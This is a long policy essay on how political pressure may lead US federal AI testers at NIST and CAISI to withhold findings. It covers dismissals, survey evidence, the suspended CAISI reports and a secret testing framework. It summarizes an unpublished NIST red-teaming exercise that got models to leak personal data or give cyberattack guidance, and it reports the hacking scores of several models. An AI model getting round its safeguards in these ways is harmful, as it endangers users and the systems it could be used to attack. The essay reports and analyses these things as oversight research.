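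These models show that decent people can have reasons to distort their advice, but they don't show how many do so. The best evidence on incentives covers US federal employees in general and isn't specific to AI work.

Spenkuch and colleagues matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. Political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. The party makeup of career staff hardly changed with the president, and their political agreement with the president had no detectable effect on their careers.

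They then compared how each of more than 15,000 procurement officers, who manage government contracts, performed under presidents of their own party and under other presidents. When the president was from another party, cost overruns grew by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect appeared around both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump transitions, mostly in large and uncertain contracts, where the officer's effort matters more. Officers didn't receive harder contracts under a president from another party, and the link between their performance and promotion didn't change.

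The researchers favor morale as the explanation. In more than 5.5 million answers to an official survey, employees who were likely to be Democrats reported more effort and more attachment to their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. The survey didn't ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from sex, minority status and department, and they call this part of the evidence suggestive.

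The study found that over two decades career staff suffered no visible penalty for belonging to a party other than the president's, which is reassuring. But their work still got slightly worse, even without any threat. An AI tester who dislikes the president's policy may likewise run fewer tests because she is discouraged, and an outsider could easily mistake that for fear.

Senior staff may have more to worry about. Limbocker and Richardson (2016) combined salary records and campaign contributions with a survey of over 3,500 senior federal executives, and found evidence that politics affected civil servants' pay even after controlling for merit. In *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, Richardson (2017) found that when political appointees have more of the influence over policy, career staff leave more often and invest less in expertise. In a later article, also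 based on a survey of executives, Richardson found that those who disagreed with their agency's appointees were more likely to think the agency politicized, and that those who thought so were more likely to leave and did less to build expertise.

This finding calls for some caution, since people who dislike their bosses' policies may both call the agency politicized and look for another job. But if the finding is right, the damage begins before anyone hides results, because a tester who never learned how to detect deception is unlikely to find it.

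Resignations can also give the officials who stay more reason to hold back. In the mathematical model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020), moderates are the most likely to quit over a president's policies, while more extreme officials may be willing to wait him out. If that happens in practice, the president's suspicion that the remaining critics are zealots becomes more accurate, and the honest critics who remain have more reason to avoid sounding like critics.

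The evidence that comes closest to showing officials staying silent is from Israel, where the government tried to curtail the Supreme Court's power and replace legal advisers with political appointees. *Career civil servants socially embedded responses to democratic backsliding* reports a survey of and interviews with career civil servants about the plan. Those who saw it as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave, and less likely to speak up or exert themselves at work. They expected to lose influence, so they may have kept quiet because they thought speaking up was useless (a small *b* in the decision rule) rather than dangerous (a large *c*).

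### Dismissals that officials could learn from

Officials can gauge *c* by watching what happens to other people. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported only 73,000 new jobs for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence.

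The president himself gave the number as his reason, which made the lesson very clear to anyone who produces government measurements. Her former staff still published bad numbers. The bureau's next monthly report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. The BLS publishes on a fixed schedule, so people would have noticed a missing report, but an AI testing team usually has no such schedule.

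The reasons for the dismissal most closely related to AI testing are much less clear. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter fight with the administration. The department gave no real reason. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In Mitchell's account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing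 the entry formalities.

If the reported concern is correct, the White House removed Burns because of where he had worked. He had been in the job for four days, so he can hardly have lost it over a test result. The removal was a late and clumsy way of selecting who held the post. His staff could still conclude from it, as in Morris's model, that they should avoid seeming friendly to Anthropic. A tester could apply that lesson to her reports as well as her résumé, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

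The department gave the job to Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned three months later, as the department confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 20. A department official told ExecutiveGov that everyone had understood the appointment as temporary from the start, so his departure may not have been a second purge. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

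Other agencies provide plainer examples of people who lost their jobs after disagreeing. Cameron Hamilton, the acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, lost his job in May 2025 after he appeared to break publicly with the administration over whether to eliminate the agency, CBS News reported. That disagreement was about policy, and an administration can reasonably expect its appointees to keep to its line on policy. The same month, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard fired two senior intelligence officials a week after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration, according to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*.

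Trump gave no specific reason when he announced Attorney General Pam Bondi's departure in April 2026, according to a CNN account quoted in The Week's *The high-ranking officials Trump has fired, forced to resign or moved elsewhere*. Unexplained removals may be the most effective at keeping people quiet. Other officials know roughly what to avoid when Trump fires someone over a jobs report, but when he gives no reason they have to guess, and a nervous official will avoid anything that might have led to the removal.

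These cases show what officials had reason to fear, but not that a particular AI tester was afraid or that fear explains a particular missing report. Establishing either would still require a dated draft or a remark to a colleague.

### Weaker job protection

Most of the people in these cases were appointees, but career staff have also lost some protection. On January 20, 2025, Trump signed an order to create a category of career posts called Schedule Policy/Career, for people whose work influences policy. Managers can dismiss someone in such a post without the usual procedures and appeals. The federal Office of Personnel Management estimated that the category would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce, and issued the final rule in February 2026.

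Under Trump's order, these employees don't have to support the president personally, but they must faithfully implement his policies, and failing to do so is grounds for dismissal. As written, this rule matches the traditional bargain between career staff and elected leaders, and an honest test result doesn't violate it. But a tester's superior would decide whether an alarming report was honest work or resistance to policy, and the tester would have little chance to appeal. Someone who drafts AI rules seems more likely to be put in this category than someone who runs tests, but at a small center like CAISI the same person may do both.

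Supporters of making officials easier to dismiss can reply that managers need to be able to remove staff who obstruct an elected president, and the evidence against their position is weaker than critics suggest. Georgia, Florida and Texas made it easier to dismiss state employees more than twenty years ago. The *Democracy Reform Primer Series* points out that much of the research on those reforms relies on one-time surveys taken afterwards, with no comparable data from before the changes, and that politics was less polarized when the reforms were made.

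The administration has also been considering much wider use of non-disclosure agreements in federal agencies, and Virginia Democrats responded with a bill to strengthen whistleblower protections (Wagner, 2026, *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*). Such agreements would make it riskier for officials to tell an outsider about a report that was never released.

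### How afraid are federal employees?

Late in 2025 the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, asked career employees whether they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. Only 22.5% were confident that they could, compared with 71.9% in the government's 2024 survey, according to *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026). The share who thought their organization doesn't tolerate arbitrary action, favoritism or political coercion fell from 56% to 25.2%.

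The real drop is probably smaller. About 11,000 people answered the Partnership's survey, against roughly 500,000 for the official one, and FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* explains that the two aren't directly comparable. Forrester's *Will The New Federal Government Employee Survey Meet Agency Needs?* noted that the link was public and that federal unions helped to run the survey. Unhappy people may therefore have been keener to take part. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a fall of nearly fifty points. The question was also about reporting lawbreaking, and an employee may well feel safer reporting a crime, which whistleblower laws cover, than reporting that an AI model is more dangerous than the president thinks.

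Federal employees' burnout and job searches rose well above those of other public employees during 2025, but many such measures improved by the end of the year and into 2026, according to *Federal worker engagement dropped sharply after 2025 reforms Gallup analysis finds* (2026). However, people can get used to a new regime and still fear it, and burnout is weak evidence of whether they would send their superiors bad news.

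Evidence on why an official would hold back will be harder to get from now on. Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* that OPM cancelled its government-wide survey in 2025 and formally ended it in November 2026, leaving agencies to run smaller and shorter ones of their own. Spenkuch and colleagues drew their evidence on morale from the government-wide survey. Also in November 2026, two former officials spoke to the Associated Press about CAISI on condition of anonymity, saying they wanted to avoid repercussions for the people who still work there.

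## Findings kept from the public, without an order and with one

Nobody knows how many completed findings officials have kept from publication, but two cases in federal AI testing have come to light since the end of 2024. In the first, NIST never released a report on how people could make AI systems misbehave, and no order to withhold it has surfaced. In the second, officials around the president told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

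### The report NIST finished and didn't release

In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, as part of a research program called ARIA. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the results had never been published, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* recounts WIRED's report.

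With company representatives present, the teams attacked four products: Meta's language model Llama, an AI modeling platform called Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which is now part of Cisco. The teams found 139 new ways around the safeguards. For example, they got some systems to disclose personal data or give guidance on cyberattacks.

The number is hard to interpret. Forty experts given two days will find flaws in almost anything, and the count doesn't show how many were serious.

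The more useful result was probably the teams' finding that some categories in the NIST document they worked from, AI 600-1, were too vague to use in practice. The document sets out the risks of generative AI, including disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools. A company trying to apply it in early 2025 would have wanted to know about this finding.

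NIST had the report ready towards the end of the Biden administration. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was among the AI papers NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

### How much does fear explain?

None of these sources described an instruction to withhold the report. Trump's team had no authority over NIST before January 20, 2025, so it couldn't have given one. If the sources are right, whoever withheld the report in those weeks was guessing how people who hadn't yet taken office would react, which is an unusually clear example of Friedrich's anticipated reactions.

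After January 20, the reason for withholding the report is less clear. An official who still hadn't released it in February could point to Trump's instruction to review the work done under Biden's AI order, though that instruction didn't mention the exercise. Officials may have withheld the report at first out of self-restraint, and later because they read the instruction cautiously.

A president's dislike of bad news can't be the whole explanation for why the report wasn't released. The best evidence is a former NIST staff member's statement to WIRED that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, although Biden had told his officials to look for dangers in AI. The former staff member compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco, and so evidently blamed more than slow paperwork. It is still unclear who was applying the pressure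 before the election and whether this report would have come out under a second Democratic administration.

The delay may also have ordinary causes unrelated to presidents. The report criticized NIST's own guidance, and agencies are usually slow to announce that their guidance is vague. A report finished near the end of an administration also has only a few weeks to get through review. These reasons explain a delay until January well, but they explain one that lasted until August much less well.

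One participant suspected that officials buried the report because of political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory among those involved was that the government had turned its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. A president is entitled to change priorities in that way, but such a change better explains why an agency doesn't start a study than why it doesn't post a finished one.

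Trump's position changed, or at least became clearer, in July 2025, when his AI Action Plan called for the same kind of red-teaming that the researchers had done in Arlington. Officials could then have published the report and presented it as something the president had just asked for, but they hadn't done so when WIRED's story appeared the next month. But the plan also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework, and the Arlington exercise had tested systems for disinformation. A nervous official could easily have seen reasons in the plan both to publish the report and to withhold it, and had only a few weeks to decide before the story appeared.

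This was probably self-restraint, at least at first. People in a position to know said the reason was fear of the new administration, and most suspected cases lack such testimony. However, they were anonymous, they all spoke to one magazine, and people who have worked on a report tend to think it deserved to be published. No official has publicly said that they held it back and explained why.

### The instruction of June 2026

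The second case requires much less guesswork. On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

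*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the Journal also relied on unnamed sources, though it had several. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the story, replying that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

This was an instruction, though a slightly irregular one, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and Cairncross works in the Executive Office of the President. Staff at a small center are unlikely to have objected on those grounds.

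The reported reason was national security, as officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trump's order had also set up separate, classified tests. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained that month that the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run these tests jointly. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, so an evaluation that CAISI might have posted on its website would now stay secret unless he chose otherwise.

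People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The new group may also have trouble doing that work. The Brennan Center described CISA as "in tatters", with a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials gone.

### What the center published before and after

Even before June, the public had seen only a handful of CAISI's evaluations of AI models. CAISI had completed more than 40 by early May, according to an announcement covered by the Miami Herald. Those it published under Trump with a model's name in the title were about Chinese systems: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking a little later, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

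So the center was saying very little about American models before anyone is known to have told it to stop. One likely reason is that American companies lend their models voluntarily and may not want the results published. Another is that officials could see which publications their superiors liked. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised it in a NIST press release as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". A tester who found something alarming in an American model could hardly expect similar praise.

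Publication also did not stop completely in June. NIST's list of the center's output includes assessments of three more Chinese models and draft guidance on two subjects, one of them how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI. This contradicts the Associated Press's report in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

One of those assessments is surprisingly informative about the models that the secrecy was supposed to cover. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which NIST (2026) released on July 17, compares a Chinese model with American ones. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. An appendix gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and Mythos Preview (57.2%), all with their outer layer of safeguards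 switched off.

Less than six weeks after officials reportedly stopped the center's reports because of models like Mythos, the center published a measurement of how good Mythos was at hacking. The instruction may have been narrower than the press reported, or someone may have relaxed it. Reviewers also may not have minded the figure, because it made an American model look good in a report about a Chinese rival.

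Six days later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, another Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The text doesn't give separate results for the American models by name.

The national security reason only partly fits this pattern. The center reported publicly that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build software attacks in ten tests, and that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 was already free for anyone to download, and Kimi K3 was about to be. A criminal choosing a tool would surely find these results more useful than a score for an American model available only through its developer's safeguards.

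The officials can answer that silence would have hidden little, since anyone can download and test these models, and that businesses thinking of using them needed the warning. That seems right to me, though it is only a partial answer.

But the public now hears a lot about the dangers of Chinese models and very little about the dangers of American ones. An official who only wanted to please the president would have produced the same result.

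### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, made the first formal complaint on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Budd (2026) asked them to let the center do its job and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

He made the case almost entirely in terms the administration would like. He argued that open findings help American companies compete and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA and agreed that the security risks were real. Senator Ted Budd's office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared less than three weeks after that, but no evidence links it to the letter.

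Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, was blunter. On August 13, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick for the specific justification for blocking the center's reports. He also asked why the center had lost two directors and why it had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. He wanted answers by September 1.

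Khanna also raised the puzzling lack of a section on censorship in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. The AI Action Plan had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 had covered censorship.

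The president had asked for that work, so fear of him doesn't easily explain the omission. The testers may have been short of time, thought hacking more urgent, or been told to leave it out. They may also have taken the June instruction as a sign to publish as little as they could. Khanna's letter doesn't show which explanation is right.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that the center's responsibilities weren't written into law. Congress could therefore ask for reports but couldn't cite a statutory duty to produce them. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the center in November, it got a general statement about American leadership.

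### A rulebook that only some companies have read

On August 3, the White House said the voluntary testing framework Trump had asked for in June was final. It didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House kept it private anyway. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the major companies that week to clear up confusion about the rules, while smaller labs complained.

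By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework mattered to them because, as WIRED reported in August, the White House planned to extend it to open-weight models, which anyone can download, once those models reached the frontier. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warned in its newsletter that the government might in practice enforce the voluntary rules as mandatory, because it had already tried to restrict access to frontier models in other ways. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

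This case differs from the other two because the White House withheld its own framework, not a subordinate's finding. No official had to be ordered to keep it back or guess that the president wanted that. But withholding the framework makes any later finding harder to use. If officials announce that a model has passed, outsiders who haven't seen the rules can't know what the model had to do to pass.

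By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with exceptions. Hale (2026) reported the suit on September 3 in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The White House science office quickly produced 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and learned almost nothing except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

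The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to Protect Democracy that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross, who heads that office, had helped stop the center's reports in June.

### The argument for secrecy

Pages of redactions make secrecy look worse than it is. There are good reasons to keep some of this work from the public, and one directly concerns self-restraint among officials.

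The simplest reason to keep test results from the public is that they can help attackers. ABC News, which carried the Associated Press report, contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. Crash-test scores don't help anyone crash cars, but a detailed account of which software a model can break into, and how reliably, could help someone attack that software. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release for a similar reason, and it would have been odd for the government to publicize what the model could do.

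Tests also lose their value when developers know them. A company can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score then reflects the training more than the model's ability. CAISI saw something like this with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and that had not leaked into training data. Thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer who knows the threshold can aim to score just below it.

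Secrecy may even make officials more candid. A president may tolerate bad news in a classified memo that he would punish in a press release, because the memo doesn't embarrass him. Under the earlier decision rule, if privacy lowers an official's loss for a bad reception from 4 to 1, her threshold for speaking falls from 80% to 50%. If a government published everything, its testers might write down less.

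Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that this kind of secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and also for mistakes that openness could prevent. She objected to a system in which only a few powerful politicians and companies know the terms and criteria. Defenders of secrecy have little to say on that point. The framework is unclassified and the largest developers have seen a draft, so keeping it private hurts their smaller competitors more than it does hackers.

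The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for the tests than for the results. CAISI already keeps its hijacking test and biology questions private but publishes models' scores on them. It could do the same for American models, perhaps after a delay to give the developer time to fix any problems. The reason for withholding results can also stop applying. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos with extra guardrails in the same week that the Journal reported the June instruction.

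A private memo protects a candid tester only if its reader is not the person she fears. It is also much easier to ignore than a public finding, because other laboratories cannot repeat a test they have not heard of and senators cannot ask about it.

### Reporting informally to the White House

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't identify the office.

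Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

The arrangement might bring prominence and money to the center, which has only $10 million a year. A line to the White House might also get the center back into the discussion, since the June order gave it no role. Bad news would pass through fewer people, because a tester who can speak to the president's staff doesn't need NIST's director, an under secretary and the commerce secretary all to find her report worth forwarding. Cutting the four officials in the earlier example to two, each still 90% likely to pass a finding on, would raise its chance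 of arriving from about 66% to 81%.

That calculation assumes that closeness leaves the 90% unchanged, which is doubtful. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, an employee's reports get worse when she can find out what her boss thinks. A tester who talks to White House staff every week will know what they think. She may pass on more findings but slant the most important ones.

The arrangement is more worrying for being informal than for involving the White House. The president's science office has worked inside the Executive Office for decades, and the commerce secretary also answers to the president. But when reporting is informal, a White House aide can drop a hint in conversation that nobody could later trace. If the center needs to be closer to the president, a formal written arrangement would give it the same access and produce memos showing who asked for what and when.

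### How an order teaches people to guess

The June 2026 instruction was an order. It can't explain why NIST withheld its report about eighteen months earlier, but it could easily lead officials to withhold more findings without being ordered to.

In a hypothetical case from October 2026, a tester at the center finishes evaluating whether an American model deceives its overseers. Nobody has told her not to publish the evaluation, but she knows that officials stopped reports for reasons of national security, that no public document explains how far those reasons extend, and that the center has no permanent director to ask. If she asks the White House, she may get a refusal, and she will draw attention to a finding that could annoy people. So she files it as an internal memo, obeying an instruction she has partly made up.

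By the following spring she may not run such tests, because a small center has better uses for its time than work nobody will read. If the White House then lifted the pause, it would find less to release than it expected. The missing censorship results could be an early case of this, although a staff shortage would explain their absence about as well.

A public announcement that the center was free to publish would reveal a lot about what had kept its findings from the public. If evaluations of American models appeared within weeks, the order had been the main obstacle. If they didn't, the next step would be to check the confidentiality terms in the companies' agreements, since the center published so little about American models even before June. Self-restraint would become the most likely explanation only if those terms allowed publication.

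When an order keeps findings from the public, people at least know whom to complain to. The press learned of the June instruction within a week of Trump's executive order, and Budd knew which officials to write to. In the NIST case, WIRED's story came ten months after the exercise in Arlington, and the public still doesn't know who decided to withhold the report.

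## Waiting for the president before proposing AI safeguards

A president has a better claim to control his officials' proposals than their findings. Washington has an informal norm for proposals, usually put as a warning against "getting ahead of the president", which means publicly committing the administration to a position he hasn't taken.

The president may eventually agree with the official. But companies, foreign governments and members of Congress will treat her remark as the administration's view, and he will then have to adopt or disown it. Saying "We will make developers show their models to the banks first" would put him in that position.

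### The written rule

Part of the norm is written down in OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (1979), which requires an agency to send its draft bills, testimony and written views on pending bills to OMB before they leave the executive branch. OMB shows them to other agencies, tries to settle disagreements, and tells the agency how its proposal relates to the president's program. If OMB finds a conflict, the agency may not send the bill to Congress. Only agencies that the law requires to write to Congress directly are exempt.

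Agencies have more room to dissent than one might expect. An agency commenting on a bill already before Congress can keep an opinion that OMB dislikes, as long as it reconsiders the opinion first and includes OMB's full advice in its comments. It can also draft a bill without clearance when a senator asks for one, if it states that the draft doesn't commit the administration.

Suppose a tester at CAISI writes that a model guided a beginner through a cyberattack. The circular doesn't apply, because that isn't a legislative proposal. If she adds that Congress should require developers to test for this, that sentence counts as proposed legislation, even in a report meant for the public, and needs clearance. Clearance can take from several days to several months, and she can avoid the wait by deleting the sentence.

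Under the circular, agencies should also take into account "the President's known legislative, budgetary, and other relevant policies" when they draw up their yearly lists of proposals. An agency that drops an AI safeguard at this stage is guessing what the president wants, but it is doing so under written instructions, so the case falls somewhere between direction and self-restraint.

The budget director, Russell Vought, reminded agencies of these clearance rules in March 2025. In Vought (2025), *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, he wrote that one aim was to ensure that the administration "speaks with one voice" on legislation, and he included informal talking points among the things agencies must clear. The rules predate Trump. A memo from the start of the Obama administration, OMB's *Legislative Coordination and Clearance*, has nearly the same wording, and an official who thought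 Obama too keen on regulation would have needed the same clearance.

Officials who testify about the budget follow a similar rule. OMB's *Communications with the Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2025) requires them to give "frank and complete answers to all questions" but avoid volunteering personal opinions that conflict with the president's program. A witness who thinks CAISI has too little money to test models for deception should therefore say so if a senator asks, but might not bring it up otherwise. Even when asked, the witness must not reveal how much the agency originally requested.

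None of these rules covers a television interview about a possible executive order or a web page about agreements an agency has already signed, but in May 2026 the informal norm applied to both.

### Four days in May

On May 4, the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order on AI oversight. The order would create a working group of executives and officials, and the plans included a formal government review of new models, according to the passage quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This was awkward for officials who had spent a year mocking such ideas. Sacks had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

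In Reuters' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026), a White House official would neither confirm nor deny the New York Times report, saying that announcements would come from Trump and the rest was speculation. Axios got the same answer for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, which described a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models that governments use, and again the following week.

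The official was talking to reporters and didn't tell any colleague to keep quiet. But colleagues who read the coverage and had planned to defend pre-release testing in public now knew that the White House would call it speculation.

The day after CAISI announced its new testing agreements, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" under which companies would release risky models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Axios' *Behind Washington's AI safety pivot*. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the testing takes years. Perhaps without meaning to, Hassett had described about the strictest system anyone in Washington was proposing.

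Wiles replied on X that night that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers". It was only her fourth post from that account. On Thursday, a senior White House official told POLITICO (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*) that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit". The official said "one or two" people were very intent on regulation.

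Hassett later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", as Axios reported in *AI executive action stalled by infighting*. This was a retreat from his earlier remark about the FDA, which is itself a giant bureaucracy, although he had only said "possibly". There is no report that he was ordered to take it back. His colleagues contradicted him in public, and he adjusted his position. He may have been restraining himself, or he may have wanted to correct something he had overstated on television.

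At a conference in Washington that same Thursday, Emil Michael of the Pentagon appeared to endorse a different idea under discussion, that the intelligence agencies should assess models before wide release. POLITICO reported no rebuke. Michael had described the problem as fixing the government's own weak points, whereas Hassett had talked about what companies would have to prove. Both men spoke before the president had taken a position, but he soon moved in Michael's direction with the June order, which gave the NSA the final say.

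### The announcement that disappeared

CAISI's announcement stayed online for only a few days. Staff were told to take the page down without explanation, a source told Axios. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record about why the page was removed or whether the program was continuing. A person familiar with the matter later told Axios that the removal happened while the White House was working out its AI order.

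This was direction. The staff had published and then removed the page because somebody told them to, though no report identifies who.

The officials can't have thought they were ahead of the president. According to the announcement, which Axios covered in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. The companies had already signed, so CAISI wasn't proposing anything. Apparently, a published presidential plan didn't protect the officials enough while the president's staff were writing a new one.

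Taking the page down doesn't seem to have stopped the testing, since companies were still taking part in Commerce Department reviews in October. But for a while the public had less information about an existing safeguard than on May 5.

### The signing Trump called off

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led the drafting of the order, and his office tried to rush a first version through before several agencies were comfortable with it. The agencies found parts of it impractical on legal or privacy grounds and resisted so strongly that it was "effectively torn up", according to three officials who spoke to POLITICO for *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026).

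By Tuesday, May 19, the White House had a version of the executive order it was ready to describe to industry. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on Thursday, May 21.

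Sacks had given up his White House AI post in March and now co-chaired PCAST, the advisory council. He had taken part in reviewing the order that week, and officials believed he would support it. On Wednesday night he began to object that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. The next morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", according to a White House official quoted in Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*.

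The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on flights. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

The president's own senior staff had got furthest ahead of him. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were angry at the reversal, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). They hadn't defied him or gone on television, and they had a negotiated text, a date and a guest list, but they still misjudged what he would accept that day. A tester several levels below them is unlikely to judge it better.

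Trump was entitled to refuse the proposal, and the argument for deference fully applies to it. The legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein objected to how he decided. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), they argued that the White House had no reliable process for working through disagreements about AI, which left policy dependent on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". They thought the order was worth having but accepted that reasonable people could disagree. A 90-day wait is a real disadvantage to a company in a race, and a voluntary program can become the template for a compulsory one.

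### What changed by June 2

Wiles and Bessent pushed Trump to sign a scaled-back version, and he did so twelve days later, in private.

The executive order wasn't scaled back very far. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences. First, the early access period fell from 90 days to 30. Industry officials had asked for 14, so they got about four-fifths of the cut they wanted. Second, the order added another political appointee to the chain by requiring departments to consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director, where the draft had named only the director.

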